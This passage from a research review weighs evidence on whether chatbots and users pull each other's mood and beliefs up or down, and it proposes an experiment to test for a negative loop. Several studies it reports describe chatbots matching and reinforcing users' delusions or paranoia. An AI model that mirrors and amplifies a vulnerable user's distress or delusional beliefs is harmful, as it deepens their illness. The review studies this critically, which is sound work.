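Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned topics. People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01). That is about the size of the average benefit from leaving Facebook. The difference may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from the emotional conversations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the people who discussed politics were better off, and those who had emotional conversations were no worse off. However, the researchers did not randomly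 assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, combined 11 studies and found that chatbots reduced negative emotion by 0.27 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.53) but had no clear effect on positive emotion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person.

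Some studies find that mood gets worse. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, negative emotion rose from 13.1 to 16.2 among 30 people who used an AI tool for a creative task, and did not change significantly in a control group. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's other figure for the AI group's starting level, 2.75 per item, which would add up to 27.5 on the standard ten-item scale. The rise also may not reflect contagion, since a tool can frustrate people without expressing frustration.

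*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. That would be a harm, but it could happen even if the chatbot's replies were always cheerful.

### Whether users follow the chatbot's tone

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined how users and a chatbot influenced each other. In the study, 334 people discussed set topics, such as gratitude or a time they felt depressed, with GPT-4, while 193 others wrote about the same topics in a journal. People were happier after chatting than after writing, especially when the topic was negative. But a conversation lasted about five minutes and a journal entry about one, so a sad memory had more time to fade during a chat. The chat group was also nearly eight years older on average.

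GPT-4's tone followed the user's but was usually more positive. Heffner and colleagues scored each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) and estimated how each side's tone depended on the previous messages. Leaving out the constant terms, their results were

user now = 0.21 × user before + 0.35 × chatbot before

chatbot now = 0.18 × chatbot before + 0.35 × user before

So each side's tone predicted the other's equally well. If these numbers describe real influence, a message one point more negative than usual would make the user's next three messages about 0.21, 0.17 and 0.08 points more negative. The effect would pass back and forth but fade quickly. It would grow only if both 0.35 values were above about 0.8.

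The estimates are averages for people chatting briefly with a fairly cheerful model, so they don't rule out a stronger feedback loop in people with depression or in conversations with a chatbot that matches negative emotion more closely. They also measure wording rather than feelings. On the negative topics, participants had to begin by describing something bad, and many would probably have moved on to lighter subjects whatever GPT-4 wrote.

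The same problem affects Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by the maker of the chatbot Claude of 131,484 conversations in which people sought advice, support or company. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, the last three were slightly more positive on average than the first three. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that the most common result was no change and that large swings were uncommon. This is good evidence against frequent downward spirals in wording within a single conversation. But the study can't detect a spiral that develops over weeks, and a small number of people who get much worse would barely affect the averages.

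Users do not always follow a chatbot's tone. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) traced exchanges with Comment Robert, a bot that replies to posts on Weibo. Many users who began in a negative tone became more positive after an upbeat reply, but some who began in a positive tone became angry, even when the reply was supportive.

The strongest evidence of a harmful loop concerns beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users' delusional messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, which resembles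 the build-up of frustration in *Gemma Needs Help*.

Many of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study cannot show how common such loops are. Mehta and colleagues also acknowledge that one message predicting another does not prove that the first caused the second. A worsening illness could drive the user's messages while the chatbot only followed them. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) found that paranoia increased on both sides in 300 simulated conversations. A language model played the user, however, so the result shows little about how people react.

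### How to test for a negative loop

To demonstrate a negative loop, researchers would have to show that a user's low mood makes the chatbot's replies more negative, and that those replies then lower the user's mood further. They could test both in one experiment by randomly assigning half the participants to watch a mildly sad film clip before chatting and the other half to watch a neutral one. Within each half, they would randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that matches the user's emotion and others to one that gives the same information and advice in a steady, neutral tone.

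Participants would rate their mood every few messages. The sad clip should create a gap in mood between those who watched it and those who watched the neutral clip. If that gap closes more slowly with the matching chatbot, its replies are helping to prolong the low mood, and if the gap widens, mood is spiraling downward. Asking about mood directly would rule out people merely copying the chatbot's wording, and the neutral-clip groups would show whether the matching chatbot is simply less pleasant to talk to.

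The experiment would need many people because it compares two gaps rather than two averages. Wang calculated that about 346 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between two gaps takes about four times as many, or nearly 1,400.

A month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT included part of this design. It randomly assigned people to use a chatbot with an engaging voice, an emotionally neutral voice or text (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). But its main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, not mood from one message to the next. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

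Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether it feeds delusions, but an ethics committee approved Wang's experiment on mild sadness. The experiment briefly upset participants, excluded anyone in crisis and ended with an exercise to restore their mood. A longer version could ask about mood before and after every session, as Kirk and colleagues did. If the chatbot that matched users' emotions had a lasting effect, its users would start each conversation in a worse mood than users of the neutral one, and researchers could stop the trial as soon as that gap appeared.
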